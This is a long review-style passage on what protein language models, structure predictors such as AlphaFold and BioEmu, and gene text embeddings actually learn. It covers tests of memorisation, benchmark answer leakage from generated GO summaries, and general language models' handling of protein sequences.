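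PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent cancer, shows both problems. About 20% of its mutations were clearly harmful in the experiments. The ESM-2 model with 150 million weights reproduced this split, and its ranking of the mutations correlated at 0.55 with their measured effects on growth. For the smallest and largest models, the correlation was below 0.3. The smallest gave nearly all mutations scores close to zero, while the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores.

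The excess confidence has more than one cause. Proteins with more relatives in the training data tend to get higher probabilities, but chance also affects them. Five copies of an older model, ESM-1v, differed only in the random elements of training, yet their average log probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for about 10% of proteins. Hou and colleagues also found that having too many relatives in the training data did not explain the drop in accuracy at high probabilities. Models fitted separately to each family showed no such drop.

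Training on more sequences doesn't always improve a model. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested 14 versions of the protein language model AMPLIFY, each trained on the database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Average performance fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation between predictions and experimental results rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. Proteins with many known relatives generally gained more from later databases than those with few.

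Larger models appear to contain useful information that the usual score misses. After Pugh and colleagues applied their correction, the largest models became the most accurate. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, found in laboratory tests that larger ProGen3 models could generate viable proteins from a wider range of families. The larger models also gained more from additional training on measured mutation effects. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) improves ESM models by training them on one another's predictions, and challenges the view that models need more than sequences to predict mutation effects well. The decline with size therefore reflects how well raw probabilities measure fitness, and doesn't show that larger networks have learned less about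 proteins.

### Structure and function without labels

Despite these distortions, protein language models learn distinctions that nobody labelled. The contacts in Zhang and colleagues' Jacobian are one example, and the distinction between buried and exposed amino acids is another. Hou and colleagues found that models tend to give higher probabilities to the natural amino acids at buried positions and at positions where more of the possible mutations are harmful. In the largest ESM-2 model, the tenth of positions with the highest probabilities averaged 9.0 harmful mutations out of 19 possible, compared with 3.9 for the lowest tenth. The difference was larger for EVE, a model fitted to one protein family at a time, with averages of 12.8 and 1.6.

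The representations of protein language models also contain information about function. Hart and colleagues trained small classifiers on these representations to predict which reactions an enzyme speeds up and where in the cell a protein works. Choosing a suitable layer for each protein, instead of always using the last, improved accuracy by 0.4 to 7 percentage points. Similarly, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that in ESM-2 models with at least 650 million weights, most of the information useful for predicting the effects of mutations is present by the middle layers. The final layers may add little because they are trained to predict amino acids, a task that depends only indirectly on a protein's function.

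These models' embeddings contain something specific to viruses, even though most of their variation reflects familiarity. Bigot and colleagues trained linear probes to separate human viral proteins from cellular ones, keeping similar sequences out of the test set. With the larger models, the probes were almost perfect and did better than classifiers that used only perplexity, length or amino-acid composition.

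Whether protein language models appear to learn ancestry depends on how researchers test for it. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, rebuilt evolutionary trees from the distances between whole embeddings. This worked no better than counting the positions at which two sequences differ. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* examined 114 sets of related proteins and found that ESM-2 captures broad evolutionary relationships better than fine ones. Fewer than 10% of the embedding's dimensions were enough to roughly reproduce the distances from standard methods, so comparing whole embeddings may obscure the information about ancestry with the other information they contain.

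## What does a network learn from solved protein structures?

A protein language model learns only from sequences. Structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 also learn from the measured positions of atoms, which laboratories deposit in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The predicted structures are often nearly as accurate as experimental ones. Researchers disagree about whether the networks learned some of the physics of folding or learned to match new sequences to shapes already in the archive.

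### What the archive contains

Most entries come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers get many copies of a protein to pack into a crystal, pass X-rays through it, and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. This works best for proteins that hold one compact shape, so researchers often cut off floppy ends first. Proteins that sit in cell membranes are hard to crystallise. Electron microscopy needs no crystal. Researchers freeze separate molecules and average many images of them, but small molecules give faint images and flexible parts blur in the average. With either method, regions without a fixed shape usually leave gaps in the coordinates.

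Real proteins move between shapes. At equilibrium, the probability of a shape x is

p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x) / k_BT)

where E(x) is its energy, including the average effect of the surrounding water, T is the temperature and k_B is a constant. If the folded state has a free energy lower than the unfolded state by ΔG, the protein is exp(ΔG / k_BT) times as likely to be folded as unfolded. At room temperature k_BT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). An advantage of 1 kcal/mol therefore means odds of about 5 to 1, and 5 kcal/mol means more than 4,000 to 1. If both proteins made it into the archive, each would appear as one folded structure. The entry gives a low point in the energy landscape but not its depth.

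Lee and Porter (2026) point out in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that crystallography also tends to capture only a protein's most common shape. A protein that fails to fold has no structure to deposit. The archive holds many engineered variants, such as those of green fluorescent protein, but only ones that still fold.

### How AlphaFold uses structures and relatives

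*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, a network trained to predict protein structures using measured structures as the correct answers. Its inputs are a protein's sequence, a multiple sequence alignment of its relatives and, if the user supplies them, known structures as templates. A module called the Evoformer turns these into a pair representation, which holds a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids and is used to work out how far apart they are. A second module converts the pair representation into coordinates. The network then feeds its results back in and repeats the process, which is called recycling.

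AlphaFold 3 gives the multiple sequence alignment a smaller role and refines the pair representation in a module called the Pairformer. A diffusion module then starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA or a *ligand*, a small molecule that binds to the protein. Models that predict the joint structure of a protein and its ligand are called co-folding models.

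Coevolution among related proteins already provides evidence about which amino acids touch, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that a network learned about forces. To test for this, several groups have changed proteins in ways that should alter their physics and checked whether the predictions change too.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Its main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place.

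They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so it should fill the site. The third used amino acids with a very different size and polarity from the originals. For comparison, they simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often ATP would stay bound.

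| Replacement amino acids | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the site, 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms from its measured position |
| Glycine | 0.42 | ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP fully inside the site in two models, shifted but still close in the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP still in the original site |

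The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. ATP could still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocked its way in. The other two replacements are a better test, because ATP always left the site in the simulation, while the models placed it in or near the site, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

The models' training data included the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a structure the data did not include. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly and hardly moved it after any of the replacements. RoseTTAFold All-Atom placed it wrongly even in the natural protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with ligands. For the natural proteins, 78% of its high-confidence predictions put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position,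 and 42 to 52% still did after the replacements.

The models also responded to some changes in the ligand, though not always at the right point. In simulations, glucose stayed in its enzyme 81% of the time with one methyl group added and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually as more groups were added, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first, which seems too early. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative end with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out only at the highest charge, but the simulations showed no binding even at the lowest charge.

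Masters and colleagues suggest that the model's input explains much of this. A search for relatives of the altered protein would probably return the same sequences as before, so most of the input still describes a working binding site.

A newer model, Boltz-2, may have a similar weakness. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tests how well Boltz-2 separates molecules that bind a protein from molecules that don't. It matched or beat an expensive physics-based method on one protein, but did worse than simple docking software on another. It did better when the binding molecules resembled those in its training data.

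### Mutations that should destroy the fold

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) damaged whole proteins instead of binding sites. They chose 200 proteins whose structures came out after AlphaFold 3's training cut-off. Half had a single chain and half had several, and half of each group had no close relatives in the training data. They changed 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70% of the amino acids, mostly near the middle of the chain, and chose the substitutions they expected to do the most damage, such as replacing a small water-repelling amino acid with a large polar one.

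The TM-score measured how closely each prediction matched the model's own prediction for the natural protein. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means that two structures have the same overall fold. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins. It made little difference whether the training data contained related proteins. With 20% changed, the model's average confidence score was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for a confident prediction.

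The researchers had left the multiple sequence alignments unchanged for these substitutions, which could have kept the predictions from changing. But when they searched again for related sequences using the mutated ones, the predictions changed slightly less. Choosing buried positions instead of central ones also made almost no difference.

ESMFold, which predicts structures from a protein language model without a multiple sequence alignment, was more sensitive to mutations. Its predictions changed sharply as the share of mutated amino acids rose from 20 to 40%. For one protein with 40% of its amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3's prediction had a TM-score of 0.75 against the original and ESMFold's had 0.29. Nobody measured the mutants' structures, and ESMFold is less accurate on natural proteins, so this difference doesn't show that ESMFold was right. A few mild mutants may well keep their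 shape, but it is very unlikely that most proteins would do so after deliberate damage to 40% of their sequence.

The archive makes this kind of error easy to learn. It contains many pairs of proteins with the same fold and very different sequences, because evolution kept changes that preserved the fold, but almost no examples of changes that destroyed one. AlphaFold also has to output coordinates for every sequence, so it can indicate that a protein won't fold only through low confidence or a disordered-looking structure. Feldman and colleagues found that confidence partly tracks the training data. For single-chain proteins, it correlated at 0.39 with the similarity between the protein's real structure and its best match in the older part of the archive.

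### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two folds, which gives researchers a test with known answers. Lee and Porter estimate that 4 to 5% of proteins may do this. In the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, one section forms helices in one state and flat sheets in the other.

*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 proteins that switch between two folds. For most or all of them, both folds were probably in AlphaFold's training data. The tests used AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods that vary the multiple sequence alignment to get more diverse predictions. In more than 280,000 attempts, the methods together found both folds for 32 of the proteins. For seven proteins with an alternative fold outside the training data, about 280,000 further attempts succeeded with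 only one.

Some of the successes looked like memorization. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of RfaH's switching section, without related sequences or recycling, and all 25 predictions were helical. In experiments, that section forms sheets when separated from the rest of the protein. The network had apparently linked the sequence to a structure from its training data without accounting for the part of the protein that holds the helices in place.

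Retraining the network gives more direct evidence of how the training data affects it. Lee and Porter describe CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé trained on an archive that left out proteins' alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly those that involved small or moderate movements, but consistently failed on proteins that switch folds. A network can therefore learn about some movements from one structure per protein, perhaps because the same amino acids stay in contact during those movements. A change of fold replaces many of those contacts.

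Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 can infer both folds from coevolution if researchers first sort the relatives into clusters. Lee and Porter tested 12 of those clusters with CFold and got no correct structure in 1,200 attempts. They conclude that AlphaFold 2 can predict the second fold only if it trained on that fold. But it can sometimes apply a known fold to a new sequence. Given a single relative with the right structure, it predicted the missing fold of a variant of Sa1, one of the seven proteins outside the training data.

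SimpleFold, a newer and simpler model from Apple that uses no multiple sequence alignment, still missed the alternative folds of the proteins KaiB and Mad2, which AlphaFold-based methods can predict.

### Inside AlphaFold 3

*AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) looked for the source of these errors in AlphaFold 3's representations. It used 400 single-chain proteins released after the training cut-off and recorded the representations at four checkpoints: before and after the module that processes the multiple sequence alignment, and after the first and last of ten passes through the Pairformer. The earliest checkpoint already included simple statistics from related proteins, such as how often each amino acid occurs at each position.

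Linear probes recovered more of the structure at later checkpoints. The share of variation they explained in the distance between two amino acids rose from 0.31 to 0.47. Their accuracy at telling touching pairs from others rose from 0.64 to 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. These scores are modest given that the representations lead to nearly correct structures, so much of the information is probably in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

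Feldman and Skolnick also used activation patching, putting the final pair representation from a nearly perfect prediction into runs on unrelated proteins that AlphaFold 3 had predicted badly. The network's predicted distances became much more definite. This shows that the representation affects the network's certainty, but the added certainty doesn't make the predictions more accurate, because it comes from another protein's representation.

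Removing the multiple sequence alignments had a much larger effect on accuracy. The mean TM-score against the measured structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54. The type of relatives turned out to matter more than the number:

- With 99% of the relatives removed, leaving about 47 per protein, the predictions stayed largely intact.
- Five relatives that matched the protein at 30 to 60% of positions were enough for an average TM-score of 0.88 against the prediction from the full set.
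- Ten relatives that matched at more than 80% of positions helped very little.
- Up to 100 sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all.

Five sequences are far too few to calculate reliable correlations between positions. They can show which amino acids have stayed the same over a long period of evolution, and Feldman and Skolnick found that AlphaFold 3 recovered contacts between these positions best. They compare the network to a fold-recognition system, in which a few distantly related sequences are enough to retrieve a pattern learned in training. This would also explain why mutations have so little effect, because the network could still identify the original fold from the related sequences.

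The same tendency appeared in 46 pairs of structures from fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 3 gave the switching regions nearly the same shape in both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2.0 ångströms. Its predicted distances were less certain there than elsewhere, so the network still represented something unusual about those regions. Without the multiple sequence alignments, the two predictions differed more, but both were less accurate.

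### Did AlphaFold learn an energy function?

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) offers a different explanation of why AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins. Predicting a structure from physics involves scoring possible shapes and searching for the one with the lowest energy. There are so many possible shapes that a network could score them well and still fail to find the right one. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that coevolution leads AlphaFold to roughly the right shape, which a learned energy function then refines.

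To test the scoring separately from the search, they supplied the candidate structures themselves. They used 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, some nearly right and others badly wrong. For each test, they gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and one candidate as a template, but no sequences from related proteins. They removed the template's own sequence and most of its side chains so that these couldn't give away the answer. They scored each candidate by multiplying two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the candidate and AlphaFold's output.

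On average, this score's ranking of the candidates correlated at 0.925 with their true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for the task, and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta, a physics-based program. When AlphaFold predicted the same proteins without a template or related sequences, its structures averaged a TM-score of only 0.41, so it could recognise good structures that it couldn't predict on its own. The method also beat its competitors on proteins from CASP14, a prediction contest, which makes it less likely that AlphaFold had memorised the answers.

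Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any function that has its best value near the natural structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. A function can meet this definition without getting real energy differences right. When Chakravarty and colleagues used a version of Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to choose the more stable fold of fold-switching proteins, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

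These results are compatible if the learned function is accurate only close to natural structures. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reaches a similar conclusion from a study of LC8, a protein that binds many disordered proteins. AlphaFold's scores tracked measured binding strength, but the paper considers AlphaFold's energy function unlikely to resemble nature's except near the low points in energy. One would expect this because the archive's entries mark those low points. A network can learn from them what a well-packed protein looks like, but they provide little information about which of two low points is lower or how much energy it takes to unfold a protein.

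The experiments also differed in what they changed. Roney and Ovchinnikov kept a natural sequence and changed the structure, while Feldman and colleagues changed the sequence and supplied related sequences that pointed to the old structure. In the second case, a network could have a useful scoring function and still give the wrong answer because the related sequences outweigh it. Removing them wouldn't fix this, since the network would then have to search for the structure without their guidance.

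### Adding simulations and stability measurements

If the gaps in the archive cause some of these failures, other sources should help. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, tested this with BioEmu, a Microsoft model that generates many shapes for a protein, ideally in the proportions that occur at equilibrium. BioEmu takes its sequence representations from AlphaFold 2 and feeds them to a diffusion model, which the researchers trained on three sources in turn:

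1. **Predicted structures** from the AlphaFold database, grouped to encourage the model to link each sequence with several shapes.
2. **Molecular dynamics**, in which a program calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms in tiny steps. The simulations covered thousands of proteins and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated time in total.
3. **Stability measurements** for about 500,000 mutated sequences, which record how strongly each protein favours its folded state but not its shape.

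Learning from the third source required a new method. The model generates a few rough structures for a sequence, a program counts how many are folded, and training adjusts the weights to bring the folded share closer to the measured value.

One experiment isolates the effect of simulation data. The researchers took the model trained only on predicted structures and tested it on 12 small proteins for which long simulations existed. The model found the folded state but did poorly on the rest of the energy landscape. They then trained it further on simulations of 11 of the proteins and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each protein. The new versions found both folded and unfolded states, and often the stages in between. Their average error in free energy was 0.74 kcal/mol, which makes the odds between two states wrong by a factor of about 3.5.

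The full BioEmu model also responds to single mutations. Its predictions of the change in stability had an average error below 0.8 kcal/mol and a correlation of just over 0.6 with the measurements. For one mutation that puts a charged amino acid into a protein's core, it predicted partial unfolding and a stability loss of 2.1 kcal/mol, compared with a measured loss of 2.9 kcal/mol. This is a milder test than changing 40% of a sequence, but solved structures rarely show how a single mutation affects stability.

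The simulations also corrected an error that came from crystals. The archive holds two shapes for a loop of the human protein CD9, and the model trained on predicted structures generated both. After training on simulations, it generated only one. The other shape occurs in a crystal, but a single folded copy of the protein can't adopt it.

BioEmu is also biased toward ligand-bound shapes, although it models proteins without ligands. For proteins with pockets that open only when a ligand binds, it generated the bound shape in 86% of cases and the empty shape in only 56%. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the AlphaFold representations are responsible, because the archive often holds many structures of a protein with different ligands and only one or two without. AlphaFold's errors can carry over to BioEmu too. AlphaFold wrongly gives pro-interleukin-18 the shape of its relative interleukin-18,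 and *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) notes that BioEmu's range of shapes for this protein can be wrong for the same reason.

Simulations have biases of their own, because people choose the equations that describe the forces. Lewis and colleagues simulated complexin II, a largely disordered protein, with two common sets of equations. One produced a rigid, compact molecule, while the other tended to break up helices that the real protein is known to have. BioEmu's errors on its simulated test data are about as large as the differences between simulations that use different sets of equations, so matching the simulations more closely wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to real proteins.

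The successor, described in *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), also handles ligands, DNA and groups of proteins. A switch sets whether the network generates structures like those from experiments or a range of structures like that from simulations. For adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes, the experimental setting gives tight clusters of shapes, while the simulation setting gives a continuous spread. The same weights can therefore reproduce the different sets of shapes that the two sources show for one molecule.

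In the simulation setting, BioEmu2 matched simulated proteins much better than two recent structure predictors, Protenix v2 and the default version of Boltz-2, but it found only about half of the states in the simulations of proteins and protein complexes. The original BioEmu remains better for single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues attribute this to its training on the stability measurements, which they have not yet used to train BioEmu2.

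BioEmu2 also provides some support for Roney and Ovchinnikov's distinction between scoring and searching. In its experimental setting, it misplaced the parts of a 4,020-amino-acid complex by an average of 71 ångströms. When the researchers specified one contact between two of the chains, the error fell to 5 ångströms.

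## How well does written knowledge about genes and proteins stand in for data?

For many genes, a database describes in a few sentences what the protein does, where in the cell it works and which diseases involve it. A network can take these descriptions as input instead of a sequence or a structure. How well these descriptions replace the data depends on how much researchers know about the gene and where the writer got the information.

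### Three ways to represent a gene

GenePT, a method Chen and Zou introduced in 2023, turns a gene's summary in NCBI Gene, a US government database, into a vector that represents the gene. It puts the gene's symbol, such as INS for insulin, in front of the summary and passes the text to a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI.

A second option is to run the gene's protein through a protein language model such as ESM-2 and average the representations over all positions.

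The third option uses gene activity. Instruments can count the RNA copies of each gene in a single cell, and networks such as scGPT and Geneformer learn to predict hidden parts of these records. The networks treat genes as words and cells as sentences. Geneformer, for example, receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. Each gene in a network's vocabulary has a vector, as each word does in word2vec.

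A written summary of the insulin gene can state that the pancreas uses it and that insulin lowers blood sugar. The gene's sequence doesn't show the first fact, and records of gene activity don't show the second. The main argument for text is that a few sentences can condense decades of experiments whose results appear in neither kind of data.

### How the benchmarks ranked them

*Does your model understand genes?* (Kan-Tor, Danziger et al., 2024) compared eleven models by training probes to predict 312 gene properties, taken from curated databases, from each model's gene embeddings. On average, text-based models did best on genomic properties, such as whether the number of copies of a gene matters, and on regulatory functions, such as whether a gene's protein controls other genes. ESM-2 did best on protein properties. Networks trained on gene activity were better at predicting which cell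 types use a gene but worse at predicting where in the cell its protein works, as one would expect from training on RNA counts per cell.

Text also ranked near the top in other comparisons, including Zhong and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 38 embeddings. In Kan-Tor and colleagues' tests, a method that only counts occurrences of 1,024 words in each summary, ignoring their order, did almost as well as the language models. A text model with seven billion weights was no better than much smaller ones. Much of the useful information was apparently in the summary writers' choice of words.

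### Answers in the input

Many gene benchmarks take their correct answers from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard list of terms for what proteins do and where. Since 2022, NCBI Gene has filled gaps in its summaries with text from the Alliance of Genome Resources, which uses a program to turn a gene's GO terms into sentences that start with phrases such as "Involved in" or "Located in". If a network is given such a summary and then tested on GO terms, its input already contains some of the answers.

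In *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 6,172 of 19,256 human protein-coding genes (32.1%) had generated summaries. The share was 58% for genes with 1–10 publications and 6% for those with 101–1,000. On average, the generated summaries contained 29% of a gene's test terms word for word, compared with 1.4% for summaries by NCBI's curators. GenePT's 2024 text release kept the generated sentences but dropped the tags that identified their source.

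To measure the effect of the generated summaries, Wu and colleagues embedded GenePT's text with and without them, leaving only the gene's symbol where they removed a summary. They trained a separate linear probe on each version to rank 4,949 GO terms for each gene. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a term the gene has above one it lacks, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Input | No publications | 1–10 | 11–100 | 101–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
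|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenePT text | 0.962 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.862 | 0.837 |
| GenePT text without generated summaries | 0.935 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Gene symbol only | 0.936 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| Protein language model (GB.Protein-16B) | 0.951 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Frequency of each term, ignoring the gene | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.793 | 0.783 | 0.768 |

For genes with 1–10 publications, text beat the protein model with the generated summaries and lost to it without them. The remaining text was barely better than ranking the terms by how common they are. It was also worse than symbols alone, perhaps because a single probe had to handle both full summaries and bare symbols. A more flexible probe reduced the drop from 0.078 to 0.033, but the protein model still came out between the two versions of the text. (Comparing columns is misleading, because many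 genes with no publications have only broad terms that are easy to guess.)

The size of the drop is provisional because the scoring program ordered tied terms arbitrarily instead of giving half credit for each tie. Wu and colleagues no longer have the original predictions, so they can't tell how much this changed the results. The count of generated summaries doesn't depend on the scoring.

Zhong and colleagues tried to make their test stricter by accepting only GO terms backed by experiments, but that doesn't solve this problem, because the Alliance's program favours the same terms when it writes its sentences. With only experimental terms, the drop for genes with 1–10 publications grew to 0.098. The effect on benchmark averages is smaller because it occurs mostly in little-studied genes. When Wu and colleagues reran the published tests, adding the generated summaries raised the mean score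 by 0.016 in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark and by 0.010 on biological processes in Kan-Tor and colleagues'.

### Copied answers and real knowledge

Removing a summary takes away real information as well as copied answers, so Wu and colleagues also removed curator-written summaries from a matched set of genes. Scores fell by 0.054 for those genes, compared with 0.141 for the genes that lost generated summaries.

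They then replaced the generated summaries with descriptions from UniProt, a protein database whose curators write their own text. For 1,938 genes with 1–10 publications, the score was 0.909 with the generated summary, 0.905 with the UniProt description and 0.756 with neither. The UniProt descriptions contained only 3% of the test terms word for word, so a good description can evidently help as much as a list of copied answers.

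But UniProt's curators also assigned 24% of the manual GO annotations for human genes, so the same people may have written both the description and the answer. To check, Wu and colleagues switched other genes from NCBI's curated summaries to UniProt's descriptions. The terms UniProt assigned rose in the ranking by 0.038 on the same scale, relative to terms from other curators. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the shared source, but how much is unknown, because knowledgeable curators would also write more informative descriptions.

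Tests with answers from outside GO are more informative. On these tests, the generated summaries raised the flexible probe's scores by about 0.02 for predicting whether cells need a gene to survive, how rarely people carry variants that disable it, and whether its activity is specific to certain tissues. Wu and colleagues had expected little difference. The summaries do contain knowledge about genes, and they inflate a score only when the test's answers come from the annotations the summaries are based on.

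Which representation looks best also depends on the test. The next table shows linear-probe scores for genes with at most ten publications. The text combines names, NCBI summaries and UniProt descriptions, but not the generated summaries. The last column scores how well the embeddings match up genes that the same cell lines depend on, as shown by switching genes off.

| Representation | GO terms | Other properties | Genes needed by the same cells |
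|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.915 | 0.651 | 0.576 |
| GB.Protein-16B | 0.875 | 0.676 | 0.627 |
| Geneformer | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.588 |
| Text and GB.Protein-16B together | 0.921 | 0.658 | 0.627 |

Text leads only on GO terms. Geneformer leads on the other properties, but two of those concern tissue specificity, which researchers measure through gene activity, the same kind of data Geneformer trained on. Data, like text, can therefore share a source with the test. With the flexible probe, all three single representations scored about 0.74 on the other properties, so the gaps in that column mostly reflect how easily a linear probe can extract the information.

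### Genes that few people write about

Reporting bias occurs at the level of whole genes. The most popular 10% of genes account for over 60% of publications, according to a 2019 count that Kan-Tor and colleagues cite. Wu and colleagues counted 7,120 genes, out of 19,256, with at most ten publications. In 2018, Stoeger and colleagues linked this imbalance to historical reasons, such as how easy a gene was to study with earlier methods.

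Language models learn this imbalance. Wu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5, describe every gene from memory, and also used existing descriptions by the older GPT-3.5. For genes with 1–10 publications, embeddings of both sets of descriptions predicted GO terms worse than the protein model did. GPT-3.5's descriptions predicted them better than the protein model only for genes with more than 100 publications, and Qwen2.5's only for genes with more than 1,000. Newer models probably remember more, but there is still little published text about rarely studied genes for them to learn from.

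A protein sequence is available whether or not anyone has studied the protein. In another test, Wu and colleagues used experimental GO annotations that appeared after January 2023 for genes that previously had none. Among the 137 genes with at most five publications by that date, the protein model scored 0.917, compared with 0.877 for text from the older literature. The protein model had no advantage for genes with more than ten publications.

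When a gene has no literature, much of the score depends on its name. Hiding the names in the combined text lowered the score for genes with no publications from 0.941 to 0.814, below the score for ignoring the gene altogether. For genes with more than 1,000 publications, hiding them made almost no difference. Official names often identify a gene's family. For example, 531 of the 7,120 little-studied genes belong to a single family of zinc-finger genes, many of which have symbols beginning with ZNF.

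Text about an obscure gene may also be derived from sequence data. For 21% of genes with 1–10 publications, every statement about function in UniProt is based only on sequence evidence, such as similarity to a better-known protein. Removing such statements cut the text's lead over the protein model on GO terms from 0.047 to 0.025. Some of the text's advantage may therefore come from a program that had already compared the sequences.

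### Replacing the names with codes

Text models can also work with gene activity directly. Researchers list the names of a cell's genes from most to least active and give the list to a text encoder. Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025), in *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, investigated how much such an encoder relies on what it learned about genes from text.

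A classifier built on the encoder identified cell types in the pancreas partly from well-known marker genes, such as the insulin gene for the cells that make insulin. But replacing every gene name with a meaningless code reduced accuracy only moderately. Each gene kept the same code throughout, so cells of the same type still had similar lists. Giving a gene a new code each time it appeared removed nearly all of the performance. The encoder therefore got much of its information from the measurements, through overlap between the lists, and some from written knowledge. A classifier that combined the text encoder with scGPT performed better overall than one based on either alone.

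### Do text models understand protein sequences?

More surprisingly, some researchers claim that learning English prepares a network to interpret proteins. *Can linguists better understand DNA?* (2024) describes tuning the language model GPT-2 to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing, then asking it the same kind of question about two biological sequences. According to *Emergence of Biological Structural Discovery in General-Purpose Language Models*, a GPT-2 tuned only on English paraphrases recognised related proteins with about 84% accuracy. The preprint attributes this to a deep structural similarity between human language and "the language of life".

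A simpler explanation is that related proteins often share long stretches of letters, and training on paraphrases teaches a network to compare two strings. A network could therefore pass this test without having learned anything about proteins. Matching DNA to the protein it encodes is harder, because the two use different alphabets. In *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025), a GPT-2 pretrained on English, DNA and proteins scored only 0.59 on this task after the same tuning, though adding more human languages raised the score above 0.7. The newer preprint also reports 75% precision for much larger models on distantly related proteins, where matching letters should help less. But large models may have been trained on protein sequences, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of human language either.

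In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use a protein's sequence when they also have a description of the protein. The researchers asked the models about proteins' functions, pathways and locations in the cell, and another language model scored the answers.

| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
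| Intern-S1 (scientific) | 43.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Evolla (scientific) | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| NatureLM (scientific) | 6.8 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that sequences consistently act as noise, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better when the sequence was included. The evidence better supports the finding that these models got most of their useful information from the descriptions. Standard programs produced these descriptions by analysing the sequence, finding known parts and, where possible, looking up the GO terms of close relatives. The descriptions were therefore partly a translation of the sequence into words, and the relatives' terms may sometimes have come close to giving the answer.

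The latest general-purpose models are much better at using sequences. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Even for protein families with no papers about them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on real proteins but not on shuffled ones. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the comparison. Writing about proteins can't explain this, so Tu concludes that the models learned from large numbers of sequences. A model used mainly for text may therefore have learned biology from data other than written descriptions.

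In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested whether these models detect a change to a single important amino acid. They took 20 active kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and replaced an aspartate that the reaction normally requires. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon classified all 20 original enzymes as active and none of the altered ones.

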